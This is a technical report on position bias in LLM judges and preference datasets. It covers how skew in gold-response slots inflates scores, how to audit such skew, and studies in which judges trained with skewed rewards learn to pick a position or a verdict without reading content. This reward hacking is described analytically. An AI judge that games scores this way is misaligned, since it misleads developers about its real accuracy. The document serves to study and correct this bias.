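| The file lists the chosen response first | Removed | As good as before |
| One slot holds a stronger model | Removed | As good as before, though that model's style may still predict them |
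| Annotators favour one slot | Removed | Those decided by order are still wrong |

HelpSteer2-Preference contains 7,118 decided pairs, and the second slot holds about 230 more gold labels than an even split would give it. If recency bias caused the whole excess, order decided at least 230 labels. The true number could be higher, because annotators who favour the first response would offset some of those who favour the second. After reshuffling, about half of the labels decided by order would point to each slot, so counting labels by slot could not reveal them.

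Some of these labels shouldn't be called wrong, because the annotators had to choose even when two responses were equally good. The order of the responses then makes a tie look like a preference. A judge scored against the label for such a pair has a 50% chance of being marked wrong, although either verdict is defensible.

The same problem affects any method that changes the order and keeps the label. For example, Wang and colleagues added flipped copies of their pairs when they trained one type of judge. This balances the slots exactly but repeats each mistaken label in both orders.

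The two-order check in CMI-Pref-Pseudo removed labels that changed when the order was swapped, including about 11% of the musicality labels, but it left the dataset imbalanced. Reshuffling balances the slots without removing those labels, so a developer who wants both reliable labels and balanced slots needs both steps. The pairs removed by the check are likely to be the closest ones, so the remaining data may make a judge's task look easier than it is.

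Reshuffling responses before release can also destroy evidence of annotators' position bias, because detecting it requires the order they saw. Preferred responses will then be split evenly between the two positions, even if every annotator strongly favoured one. Publishers can avoid this by keeping each response's original position in a separate column.

### How to audit a dataset

An audit begins with the prompts that the judge will actually receive, after all the loading code has run. Leaving out ties, count the pairs whose gold response is first and those whose gold response is second. With n pairs and k gold responses in the second slot, the distance from an even split in standard errors is approximately

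z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

The binomial test turns the same counts into a p-value, the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven. The table applies the test to a share of 53.3% at three dataset sizes. The last column is the chance that a random sample of that size, from a large dataset with a true share of 53.3%, would give a p-value below 0.05.

| Pairs | Gold response second | p-value | 95% interval for the true share | Chance of detecting the skew |
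|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 187 | 0.22 | 48% to 59% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 533 | 0.04 | 50.2% to 56.4% | 54% |
| 7,000 | 3,731 | 0.00000004 | 52.1% to 54.5% | Over 99.9% |

HelpSteer2-Preference has sizes like these, with 6,766 training pairs and 352 validation pairs. If both parts have the same underlying skew, an audit of the training set would almost certainly find it, but an audit of the validation set would miss it about three times in four. An audit needs about 1,800 pairs to detect a skew of this size four times in five.

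A large p-value from a small sample is therefore poor evidence of balance. Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions (p = 0.458) and called this judge more balanced than GPT-4o-mini. Yet 17 of 29 is 59%, a larger skew than in HelpSteer2-Preference. That test concerned a judge's choices, but the same arithmetic applies to gold labels.

Published audits of this kind exist for multiple-choice benchmarks. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (2022) reports that the first option was correct for 910 of 1,838 questions in PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and for 781 of 1,532 in aNLI, a test of everyday inference. Neither share differs significantly from one half. The PIQA data rule out either option being correct 53.3% of the time or more. The aNLI data do not, since the 95% interval for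 the first option runs from 48.5% to 53.5%.

The binomial test assumes that the pairs are independent. They are not independent in datasets like PRISM, where one rater's scores for a single turn produce several pairs, so the p-value comes out too small. Sampling one pair per prompt is a simple remedy.

A significance test can show whether the ordering process is likely to be fair, but not whether a particular test set is safe to use. A fair coin will give a 350-pair test set a skew of more than 5 points about once in twenty tries, and a judge's score on that set depends on its actual split. Randomising the order across a whole dataset also doesn't guarantee balance in a part of it. *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark on persuasion, randomised the order of its two options, but most of the items its human annotators saw had the gold answer second. The paper warns that the annotators' choices therefore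 partly reflect correct answers rather than position bias. Alternating the gold response between the slots, as the study of reasoning models did, avoids chance imbalance, as long as the alternation is unrelated to the difficulty of the pairs.

The audit should then repeat the count within each subset, each type of label and each degree of preference. The Code subset of HelpSteer3-Preference and the two criteria in CMI-Pref-Pseudo show that a single total can hide differences within a dataset. If there are many subsets, some will look skewed by chance, so a p-value just below 0.05 in one subset out of twenty is weak evidence of a real skew.

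The last step is to split the data by source model. For each pair of models, the analyst calculates how often the second response wins in each order and averages the two rates. If the averages are close to one half, uneven sources or storage explain the skew, and reshuffling is enough. If they lean towards the same slot across many pairs of models, the annotators probably favoured that slot, and the closest response pairs need new labels from people who see them in both orders.

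## How can a judge score well without judging content?

A judge can score well without judging content if it tends to pick the response in the position that holds most of a test's gold responses. The best-documented case is a small evaluator whose reported accuracy of 95.2% fell to 64.7% once its author removed the effect of order.

### An evaluator that scored 95%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text, can be used to predict which of two replies a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, and Kirin left its weights unchanged. The preferences came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two final replies to the same conversation. A separate evaluator with 4.7 million parameters took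 the hidden states for both replies as input and produced one score for the pair. A positive score meant that the evaluator predicted a preference for the first reply.

Kirin trained the evaluator on 50,000 pairs for five epochs (passes through the data), randomly swapping the order of the replies. In the test, however, the preferred reply always came first, so π was 1. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy after the second epoch and claimed that the evaluator beat reward models, which it reported as 72% to 75% accurate. Kirin later withdrew the claim and scored the same evaluator again on all 8,552 test pairs, in both orders.

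The rerun's accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply came first, close to the original figure, but only 19.2% when it came second. The evaluator picked whichever reply came first in both orders on 75.8% of pairs. Its order-independent accuracy was 64.7% (95% interval 63.7% to 65.7%).

The always-first baseline, which does not use the responses' content, would have scored 100% on the original test, higher than the evaluator's 95.2%.

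### Four outcomes for each pair

Showing a pair in both orders produces two verdicts, which can combine in four ways. The published figures are enough to work out how often each combination occurred.

| Outcome | Preferred reply first | Preferred reply second | Share of pairs | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | Right | Right | 19.1% | 94.9 − 75.8 |
| First reply in both orders | Right | Wrong | 75.8% | Reported |
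| Second reply in both orders | Wrong | Right | 0.1% | 19.2 − 19.1 |
| Wrong in both orders | Wrong | Wrong | 5.0% | Remainder |

Because the published figures are rounded, the true share for "second reply in both orders" could be anything from zero to about 0.25%.

The evaluator chose the same reply in both orders on only 24.1% of pairs, and it was right on 79% of those. The original test marked it correct on those it got right and also on the 75.8% of pairs where it picked whichever reply came first. Nearly all of its errors came from pairs where it preferred the worse reply strongly enough to override its bias toward the first one, so reading the replies could only lower its score on that test.

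Averaging the accuracies for the two orders gives 57.1%, with half credit for every pair on which the verdict followed the slot. The order-independent figure is higher because it also uses the size of the scores, which carry some information about content even when the verdict doesn't change.

### Splitting the score into content and order

Let s(c, r) be the evaluator's score when the preferred (chosen) reply c comes first and the rejected reply r comes second, and let s(r, c) be its score after a swap. Kirin splits these two numbers by halving their difference and their sum, the same method that *The Format is the Filter* applies to verdicts:

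content part = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

A positive content part favours the preferred reply, and a positive order part favours the first slot. The order offset, which is the mean of the order part over all pairs, was +1.26 for this evaluator. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part.

The next table shows what an order part of 1.26 does to four invented content parts.

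| Content part | Score, preferred reply first | Score, preferred reply second | Result on the original test | Result from content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +3.26 | −0.74 | Right | Right |
| +0.5 | +1.76 | +0.76 | Right | Right |
| −0.5 | +0.76 | +1.76 | Right | Wrong |
| −2.0 | −0.74 | +3.26 | Wrong | Wrong |

The row for −0.5 explains the inflated score. There the evaluator rates the worse reply slightly higher, but its bias towards the first slot makes it choose the better one. The gap between 94.9% and 64.7% means about 30% of the test pairs were of this kind.

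A constant preference for one position and a weak sensitivity to content are enough to explain the results. If the order part is exactly 1.26 for every pair and the content part is normally distributed, the accuracies of 94.9% and 19.2% imply that the content part has a mean of about 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 1.0. It would then be above zero for 64.9% of pairs, close to the measured order-independent accuracy of 64.7%.

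The evaluator had therefore learned something about the replies. Even on the pairs where its verdict followed the slot, the content part favoured the preferred reply about 60% of the time. Picking the longer reply is right on only 52.9% of the test pairs, so length alone can't explain 64.7%. Kirin notes that the evaluator could still be using length in less direct ways.

Skew in the test order inflated the score; the training order was random. On a test in random order, the evaluator would have scored 57.1%. Its position bias added about 30 points to its score on the skewed test, but would have lowered its score on a balanced test by almost 8 points.

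A simpler model in the same study, a linear probe, could not have had this fault. Its score was a weighted sum of the difference between the two replies' hidden states. The sum had no constant term, so swapping the replies exactly reversed the sign of the score, and the order part was always zero. The evaluator also starts from a difference between the replies, but it passes that difference through further layers that can favour one sign over the other.

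The probe's reported accuracy was also inflated, but for a different reason. Kirin had entered each pair twice, once as a difference and once as its negative, then split the rows randomly between training and test. Many test rows were therefore negatives of training rows, and accuracy reached 84.5%. Keeping both rows of each pair on the same side of the split and correcting a truncation error lowered it to 61.5%. Scoring in both orders would not have caught this mistake, because the probe already treated the two orders alike.

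### Why the swap check missed the fault

The first version of the paper included a check for order. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the original and swapped scores. When a score was higher in one order, it was reliably lower in the other, and Kirin took this as evidence that the evaluator was working well. The correlation on the full test set was −0.93.

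Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the correlation. In the invented example below, three pairs have a correlation of −1 with or without the constant.

| | Scores in one order | Scores after swapping | Correlation | First slot picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | −1.0, −0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 3 of 6 times |
| Offset of 1.26 | 2.26, 1.76, 0.76 | 0.26, 0.76, 1.76 | −1 | 6 of 6 times |

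A correlation near −1 shows that the content part varies much more from pair to pair than the order part does. If the two parts are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between the scores is

(V_order − V_content) / (V_order + V_content)

where V is the variance of each part. A value of −0.93 implies that the order part's standard deviation was only about a fifth of the content part's. The lean was large but nearly the same for every pair, which is the kind of lean that correlation is worst at detecting.

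Counting verdicts on the same 100 pairs would have worked, because at the rate in the full test, the evaluator would have picked the first reply in both orders on about 76 of them.

### A collapse that did not happen

The fixed order also gave a misleading picture of training. The first version of the paper reported that test accuracy rose from 83.3% after one epoch to 95.2% after two, then fell to 62.4% by the fifth. It attributed the peak to a learning-rate schedule (the rule that sets how much each update changes the model) that happened to stop training at the right moment. The table gives the rerun's results. Except for epoch 2, the accuracies with the preferred reply second are calculated from Kirin's averages over the two orders.

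| Epoch | Preferred reply first | Preferred reply second | Order-independent accuracy | Order offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 39.8% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 19.2% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 33.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 63.2% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 67.2% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Order-independent accuracy rose slightly and then levelled off. The peak and collapse came from the order offset growing and then disappearing. The mean offset doesn't fully describe the position bias, though. At epoch 4 it was slightly negative, yet the evaluator still did a little better when the preferred reply came first, so the offset must have varied between pairs.

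The checkpoint (the saved copy of the evaluator) with the best test score also had the strongest lean. Choosing it made little difference to how well the evaluator assessed content, since the order-independent accuracies at epochs 2 and 5 are within each other's margin of error. The choice would have mattered more in use, because on pairs shown once in random order, the epoch 2 checkpoint would be right 57.1% of the time and the epoch 5 checkpoint 65.1%.

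Accuracy on the training data, measured in random order, rose from 60% to 70% over the five epochs, so at epoch 2 the evaluator seemed to do far better on new pairs than on the pairs it had learned from. This gap was a warning sign, visible from the start, that the fixed order was raising the test accuracy, but the first version of the paper attributed it to random order lowering the training accuracy. Kirin does not explain why an offset grew at all when the training order was random and gave neither slot a lasting advantage.

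### One judge, two fixed orders

Larger judges that write out their reasoning can show the same pattern. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Rubric-ARM in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Rubric-ARM writes a list of criteria for a prompt, then compares two responses against it. They tested it and four other judges with the responses in the dataset's original order, with every pair reversed, and with each pair reversed at random.

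The table covers three of their six benchmarks, all of which test whether responses follow instructions such as using certain keywords. Each cell gives accuracy in the original, reversed and random orders. The last column gives the difference between a judge's highest and lowest accuracy on each benchmark, averaged over all six.

| Judge | PPE-IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
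| RRM-7B | 29.6 / 75.8 / 51.0 | 30.2 / 74.2 / 53.2 | 62.3 / 74.2 / 68.2 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 54.8 / 50.4 / 55.2 | 53.8 / 54.1 / 55.2 | 81.8 / 69.9 / 71.3 | 4.6 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 52.8 / 54.7 / 51.0 | 53.2 / 60.6 / 56.5 | 78.3 / 68.4 / 70.3 | 6.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8 / 67.2 / 67.0 | 66.4 / 64.4 / 65.4 | 80.9 / 78.5 / 80.8 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 / 71.0 / 70.8 | 65.3 / 66.9 / 65.9 | 86.1 / 87.9 / 86.1 | 1.3 |

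On PPE-IFEval, RRM-7B and the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B average 52.7% and 52.6% accuracy over the two fixed orders, but RRM-7B is 25 points behind in the original order and 25 points ahead in the reversed order. A researcher who used only the reversed order would also conclude that RRM-7B is better than Rubric-ARM, even though Rubric-ARM is about 20 points more accurate in random order.

Xu and colleagues do not say which slot holds the gold responses in the original order, but the size of RRM-7B's gap shows that most of them must sit in the same slot. Let F be a judge's accuracy when the gold response is first and S its accuracy when it is second. If the judge's lean doesn't depend on how the dataset arranged a pair, the gap between the two fixed orders is

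(2π − 1)(F − S)

On PPE-IFEval the gap is 46.2 points. The two accuracies add up to 105.4 points, so F and S can differ by at most 94.6 points. The gold response must therefore be in the same slot in at least 74% of pairs. The same calculation gives at least 73% for IFBench.

Which slot RRM-7B favours is still unknown, because it depends on where the original files put the gold response. If they put it first, as many files with chosen and rejected fields do, RRM-7B favours the second slot; otherwise, it favours the first.

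The imbalance makes the other judges' results on these two benchmarks more informative. On a balanced dataset, a judge with a strong lean could still show a small gap, because reversing every pair would leave π at 0.5. On PPE-IFEval and IFBench, a strong lean would produce a larger gap, so Rubric-ARM's gaps of 0.8 and 1.6 points mean its lean there is small. Low position bias does not guarantee good judgment. The Qwen version of RM-R1-7B is also fairly steady on PPE-IFEval, but it is barely better than chance.

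RRM-7B's choices on that benchmark seem to have depended very little on content. If each fixed order keeps all the gold responses in one slot, the bell-curve calculation that worked for Kirin's evaluator gives RRM-7B an order-independent accuracy of about 53%. Kirin's evaluator had a stronger position bias but was also better at judging content.

Gaps of five or six points in the table could be due to chance. Accuracy in random order should fall roughly midway between the two fixed orders, but it often doesn't. On FollowBench, which the table omits, RRM-7B scored 53.8% and 64.7% in the fixed orders and 65.5% in random order.

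The differences on InfoBench are larger. RRM-7B scores 11.9 points higher in the reversed order, while the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B scores 11.9 points higher in the original order, which suggests that they are biased towards opposite positions. RM-R1-7B scores 19.5 points higher than RRM-7B in the original order and 4.3 points lower in the reversed order, so their ranking depends on the order.

### Image pairs with the preferred image first

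Judges that compare images can also score higher when the order is skewed. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested three vision-language models on HPDv3, a dataset in which each item has a text prompt and two images, one of which people preferred. The paper reports accuracy with the images in their original order, which it calls forward, and with the images swapped.

It also tested each model with written criteria in its prompt, and with those criteria plus examples of human preferences from the benchmark's training data.

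| Judge | Added to the prompt | Forward | Reverse | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Nothing | 84.5% | 49.9% | 67.2% | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | Nothing | 88.7% | 56.1% | 72.4% | 32.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nothing | 91.7% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Criteria | 86.0% | 54.4% | 70.2% | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | Criteria | 90.2% | 62.0% | 76.1% | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Criteria | 92.2% | 64.4% | 78.3% | 27.8 |
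| Qwen3-VL-8B | Criteria and examples | 90.1% | 79.8% | 85.0% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | Criteria and examples | 93.4% | 84.1% | 88.8% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Criteria and examples | 95.2% | 86.3% | 90.8% | 8.9 |

The forward order almost certainly puts the preferred image first in every pair. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), who created the dataset in *HPSv3*, state in the dataset's documentation that they always store the preferred image first, and they describe the test file the same way. This assumes only that the later study kept this order when it loaded the images. If it did, all three models lean towards the first slot.

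Using only the forward order would have reversed the paper's comparison with HPSv3, a reward model that scores each image separately and is right on 76.9% of HPDv3 pairs. All three models beat that figure in the forward order, Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost 15 points. Without written criteria, all three fall below it when their accuracy is averaged over both orders, as it is in the paper's main results.

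*Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes Qwen3-VL-8B's 49.9% in the reverse order as near-random, but the model wasn't guessing. If it had been, it would also have scored about 50% in the forward order, where it scored 84.5%. Since the two accuracies add up to 134.4%, the pairs it got right in both orders must outnumber those it got wrong in both by 34.4% of the dataset. In the reverse order, its ability to judge images and its bias towards the first slot happened to cancel out.

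If the preferred image was always first in the forward order, the accuracies also imply that Qwen3-VL-8B picked the first image in both orders on 35% to 50% of pairs, GPT-5 on 33% to 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30% to 39%. These shares are well below the 75.8% for Kirin's evaluator but large for models that judge images reasonably well.

By the bell-curve calculation, order-independent accuracy is about 69% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 75% for GPT-5 and 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order offset is a little over half the standard deviation of the content part for all three. The gap still shrinks slightly from the weakest model to the strongest, because a similar lean changes fewer verdicts when a model distinguishes the images more clearly. This supports the paper's view that greater capability alone does not remove position bias.

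### A favourite letter in multiple-choice questions

A model's lean toward one position can also combine with a skew in where the correct answers appear when there are more than two options. In *ToolGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to build a test of whether models can use scientific software. GPT-5.5 wrote questions with four numerical options and a proposed answer, and a program reproduced the proposed answer for 478 of them. To remove questions that didn't need the software, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer each one three times without it and rejected those it got right at least twice.

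The options stayed in the order GPT-5.5 wrote them. GPT-5.5 put the proposed answer at C in 43.9% of the questions. GPT-5.4 chose C in 66% of its calls, and it was right 86.0% of the time when the answer was C and 29.4% of the time otherwise.

These figures imply that GPT-5.4 was right in about 54% of calls overall. When the correct answer was A, B or D, it still chose C about half the time. On one question where the correct answer was B, it chose C in all three calls, and the pipeline kept the question as difficult.

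Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test, shuffling the options separately for each call and matching the model's choice to the answer by its value instead of its letter. Accuracy now ranged from 28% to 33% across positions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Of the 260 questions the original test had rejected as easy, 191 no longer counted as easy.

Some easy questions had also been mislabeled as difficult. Of the 127 questions labeled easy in the shuffled test, 69 were among the original 260 and the other 58 had been labeled difficult. In total, the label changed for 249 of the 478 questions (52%). Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the model's answers can vary between calls.

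A preference for the letter C explains only part of the drop in accuracy. If GPT-5.4 had kept the same accuracy for each letter after the answers were spread evenly, it would have been right about 44% of the time (a quarter of 86.0% plus three quarters of 29.4%). The rest of the drop may have occurred because GPT-5.5 had arranged its wrong answers in a regular pattern that shuffling destroyed, or because the change from letters to values affected how GPT-5.4 chose.

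Shuffling also left one clue in place. The proposed answer was one of the two middle values in 80% of questions, so a rule that picks one of those two at random, without reading the question, is right 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 did worse than that on the shuffled questions.

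## Does training on imbalanced data teach a judge to follow position?

Training on imbalanced data probably does teach a judge to favour the slot that usually holds the gold response. This is mainly an inference from how training works. The closest experiments involve skewed verdicts, such as far more "correct" labels than "incorrect" ones, or answers that always appear in the same place. None of them trained a pairwise judge at several values of π.

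### How supervised training builds an offset

Consider the simplest judge that can use both position and content. Let x measure how much better the first response looks than the second. The judge gives the first response a probability of

P(first) = σ(b + wx)

where σ is the sigmoid function, b is the order offset and w is the weight on content. Suppose training starts with b and w at zero, so the judge gives both responses a probability of 0.5 on every pair. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the gold label, and each update moves b and w in the direction that lowers the average loss.

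For a single pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the offset b is P(first) − y, where y is 1 if the gold response is first and 0 if it is second. At the start, the average gradient is 0.5 − π. This is zero on balanced data, so the average gradient does not change b. At π = 0.7 it is −0.2, so the first update raises b.

The weight on content, w, starts growing at the same time. Suppose x averages m when the gold response is first and −m when it is second. The initial gradient for w is then −m/2 for any value of π. The weaker judge in the earlier examples is right on 65% of pairs from content alone, which makes m about 0.39 if x has a standard deviation of 1. The initial gradient for w therefore has a magnitude of about 0.19, close to the 0.20 for the offset at π = 0.7. A real network probably learns the offset sooner, because it can make one answer more likely without using the text,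 but must learn to compute something like x from the text.

If training changes only the offset b, b settles where σ(b) = π. By then, the gradient on content has shrunk to 4π(1 − π) times its initial size.

| π | Initial push on the offset | Offset at which it settles | Loss with the offset alone | Remaining push on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.847 | 0.611 | 84% |
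| 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.197 | 0.325 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.595 | 0.056 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | Grows without limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0% |

At π = 1, a larger offset always lowers the loss, so the judge can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without using content. At π = 0.7, the offset alone removes only about an eighth of the initial loss. The judge still does badly on the 30% of pairs whose gold response is second, and only content can distinguish them from the rest, so training continues to reward learning content.

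At moderate values of π, the judge learns position as well as content. If the evidence from content follows the bell curves used earlier, a fully trained judge weighs content correctly and adds an offset of ln(π/(1 − π)). The next table gives its accuracy on balanced data.

| π in training | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 74% |

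Order-independent accuracy, which excludes the offset, stays at 65% for the weaker judge and 85% for the stronger one in every row. When trained at π = 0.9, the weaker judge does no better than chance on balanced data when each pair is shown once, even though its ability to assess content is unchanged.

Most judges start as pretrained models that already favour one slot. The initial gradient for b is the judge's average P(first) minus π, so training at π = 0.7 would reduce the lean of a judge that starts with an average P(first) of 0.8. Other sources of an offset are also possible, since Kirin's evaluator developed one even though its training order was random.

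### When the reward is only right or wrong

Developers also train judges by reinforcement learning. The judge produces a verdict and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the gold label and 0 if it does not. A judge that always answers "first" earns π on average. If F and S are again a judge's accuracies when the gold response is first and second, its average reward is

πF + (1 − π)S = (F + S)/2 + (π − ½)(F − S)

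The term (F + S)/2 is the judge's accuracy on balanced data. The other term rewards leaning towards the more common slot. At π = 0.7, if F exceeds S by 50 points, this term adds 0.10, the same as a 10-point increase in accuracy on balanced data would add.

A right-or-wrong reward favours a more extreme lean towards the first response than supervised training does. At π = 0.7, a judge that has learned nothing about content minimises the supervised loss by giving the first response a probability of 0.7. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the same judge does best by always choosing the first response. If it chooses the first response with probability p, its average reward is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), which rises until p reaches 1. This is also true at π = 0.51, but the average reward then rises much more slowly with p.

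Once a judge always picks the same position, further training may not easily correct it. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several verdicts for each prompt and reinforces those that receive more than the average reward for that prompt. If all the verdicts agree, they receive the same reward and the judge learns nothing from the prompt. With four samples, a judge that answers "first" 90% of the time regardless of content would give four identical verdicts on 66% of prompts, and one that answers "first" 99% of the time would do so on 96%.

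Training has stalled in this way in practice. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, sampled four verdicts per prompt when they trained judges of mathematical reasoning. In early runs, the verdicts for each prompt became identical, and progress stopped after about 200 updates. They restored progress by changing a limit on update size, which kept the verdicts varied. They do not attribute the stall to imbalance.

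### Judges trained on skewed verdicts

The StepWiser judge takes a problem, the reasoning so far and one new step, then writes an analysis and classifies the step as correct or incorrect. To label a step, Xiong and colleagues had a model complete the solution 16 times from that point and counted how often it reached the right answer. They tried three rules for turning these counts into labels. The most lenient rule, which labels a step correct if any completion succeeds, labelled 70.2% of the steps from their 1.5-billion-parameter model as correct. Another rule, which compares the success rates before and after the step, labelled 56.5% as correct.

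In early experiments, they found that judges could get a high reward by answering "correct" most of the time. They therefore discarded examples with the more common label until both labels were equally frequent. To measure the effect of this balancing, they also trained 7-billion-parameter judges without it and tested them on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or accept the solution as correct. The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on incorrect solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low.

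The accuracies in the table are averages over the benchmark's four parts, calculated from the published figures.

| Labelling rule | Training data | Solutions with errors | Correct solutions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any completion succeeds | Balanced | 55.0% | 52.9% | 53.8 |
| | Unbalanced | 28.4% | 68.7% | 40.0 |
| Success rate and progress combined | Balanced | 63.9% | 60.3% | 61.9 |
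| | Unbalanced | 38.2% | 70.3% | 49.4 |
| Success rate compared with previous step | Balanced | 58.9% | 62.8% | 60.5 |
| | Unbalanced | 35.8% | 72.8% | 47.9 |

Without balancing, the judges accepted more correct solutions but found far fewer errors, as expected from the reward analysis. They may also have become worse at judging content. On Omni-MATH, one of the four parts, accuracy on solutions with errors fell by 20 points or more under every rule, while accuracy on correct solutions stayed almost the same, although a bias towards answering "correct" should have raised it. Xiong and colleagues report that unbalanced training became unstable and eventually collapsed, which could explain why the judges lost more accuracy on solutions with errors than they gained on correct ones.

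These results don't show how the damage grows with the size of the skew, because the published label shares are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the ablation used the larger one.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained a model to solve maths problems and critique its own solutions. Each critique ends with a verdict of correct or wrong, and earns a fixed reward if the verdict is right. Their analysis uses the same expected reward as above, with the two verdicts in place of the two slots. They assume that, over a short stretch of training, when accuracy on one label rises, accuracy on the other falls by the same amount. The push towards answering "correct" is then proportional to 2p − 1, where p is now the share of solutions that are correct.

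For Qwen2.5-7B, p rose from about 0.1 early in training to 0.45 later, so 2p − 1 went from −0.8 to −0.1. The push was always towards "wrong" but became much weaker. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of handling the skew and tested the critiques on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

| Training method | Critique accuracy on balanced test |
|---|---|
| Solutions sampled at random | 74.9% |
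| Random sampling, with larger rewards for the rarer label | 77.4% |
| One correct and one wrong solution per question | 78.6% |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to training on skewed data and testing on balanced data. The loss in accuracy is small, at 3.7 points. Larger rewards for the rarer label recovered 2.5 of those points, which suggests that the skew caused much of the loss. The third method also drops questions that the model always solves or always fails, so the remaining 1.2 points could have another cause. The published accuracies are not split by label, so they don't directly show that the model leaned towards "wrong".

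Another experiment in the same paper does show a model leaning toward the verdict with the higher reward. The training data was balanced, but the reward was 0.8 for correctly accepting a solution and 0.6 for correctly rejecting one. The model then accepted a larger share of the correct solutions, but more of the solutions it accepted were wrong. Reversing the two rewards had the opposite effect. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 on balanced data create the same incentive as equal rewards on data in which 57% of solutions are correct, so even a modest skew in the incentive can shift a judge's verdicts.

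The model can also create the imbalance itself. When the researchers trained the model only on critiques but kept using it to generate new solutions, it appeared to drift towards producing wrong solutions, which is easy, and labelling them all wrong.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *FROM FAITHFULNESS TO CORRECTNESS*, trained a judge on answers to search queries in which annotators had labelled 86.86% of sentences as correct. After supervised training, reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate labels made the judge worse at finding incorrect sentences. The judge improved on the supervised version only when they added a bonus for finding errors and a penalty for missing them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged sentences that were incorrect, rose only from 0.338 to 0.345. They partly blame the imbalance, but also suggest that the task left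 reinforcement learning little to explore.

All three studies concern the balance of verdicts on single items. The reward arithmetic is the same for slots, but a slot experiment could better isolate the effect of balance. Balancing the labels on single solutions changes which examples the judge sees or how much each one counts, because rearranging a correct solution can't make it wrong. With preference pairs, a researcher can change π by swapping responses and keep every pair in the training set.

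### Training on answers in fixed places

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models to answer questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. In the training data, the answer was always in the first sentence. One model, BERT, scored only 37.5% when tested on answers from anywhere in the passage. It reached 81.6% when the training method corrected for the skew, so the biased data still contained enough information to learn the task. This resembles training at π = 1, although marking words in a passage differs from choosing between two responses.

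In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) studied Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions by scoring each option. They fine-tuned one version on 2,818 rows with the options in their original order, and another on the same rows with the options shuffled every epoch. They then tested both versions on 951 questions, showing each question with its options in several orders. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changed with the order.

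| | Before fine-tuning | Fixed order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 25.8% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy, correct option first | 77.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy, correct option last | 67.0% | 85.7% | 86.9% |

Fine-tuning without shuffling produced most of the fall in the flip rate. Shuffling lowered the rate by a further 4.2 points in this comparison, but its true effect may be smaller. Across training runs with different random seeds, the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it. The averages differ by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance with only four runs of one kind and three of the other.

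The researchers also gave the models 12 options with identical descriptions, so that content could not favour any of them. Before fine-tuning, the most likely slot received 4.9 times the probability of the least likely one. This ratio fell to 1.4 after training in a fixed order and to 2.2 after training with shuffling. Shuffling did not remove the preference for certain slots, and by this measure it left more bias than fixed-order training did.

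This experiment provides little evidence about imbalance, because the correct option was spread evenly over the slots by design. Favoring one slot overall would not have helped the model. However, because the order was fixed, the model could still learn to link a particular option to its usual slot. If "billing" is always listed first, a model can learn to choose the first slot for billing questions without reading the word, and its answers will then change when the options move.

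### Examples in the prompt

A skew in the worked examples in a judge's prompt can also affect the judge, without changing its weights. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They gave it four examples with verdicts and varied how many were acceptances. They used the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks throughout, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge.

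| Acceptances among the four examples | Share accepted, NExT-QA | Share accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
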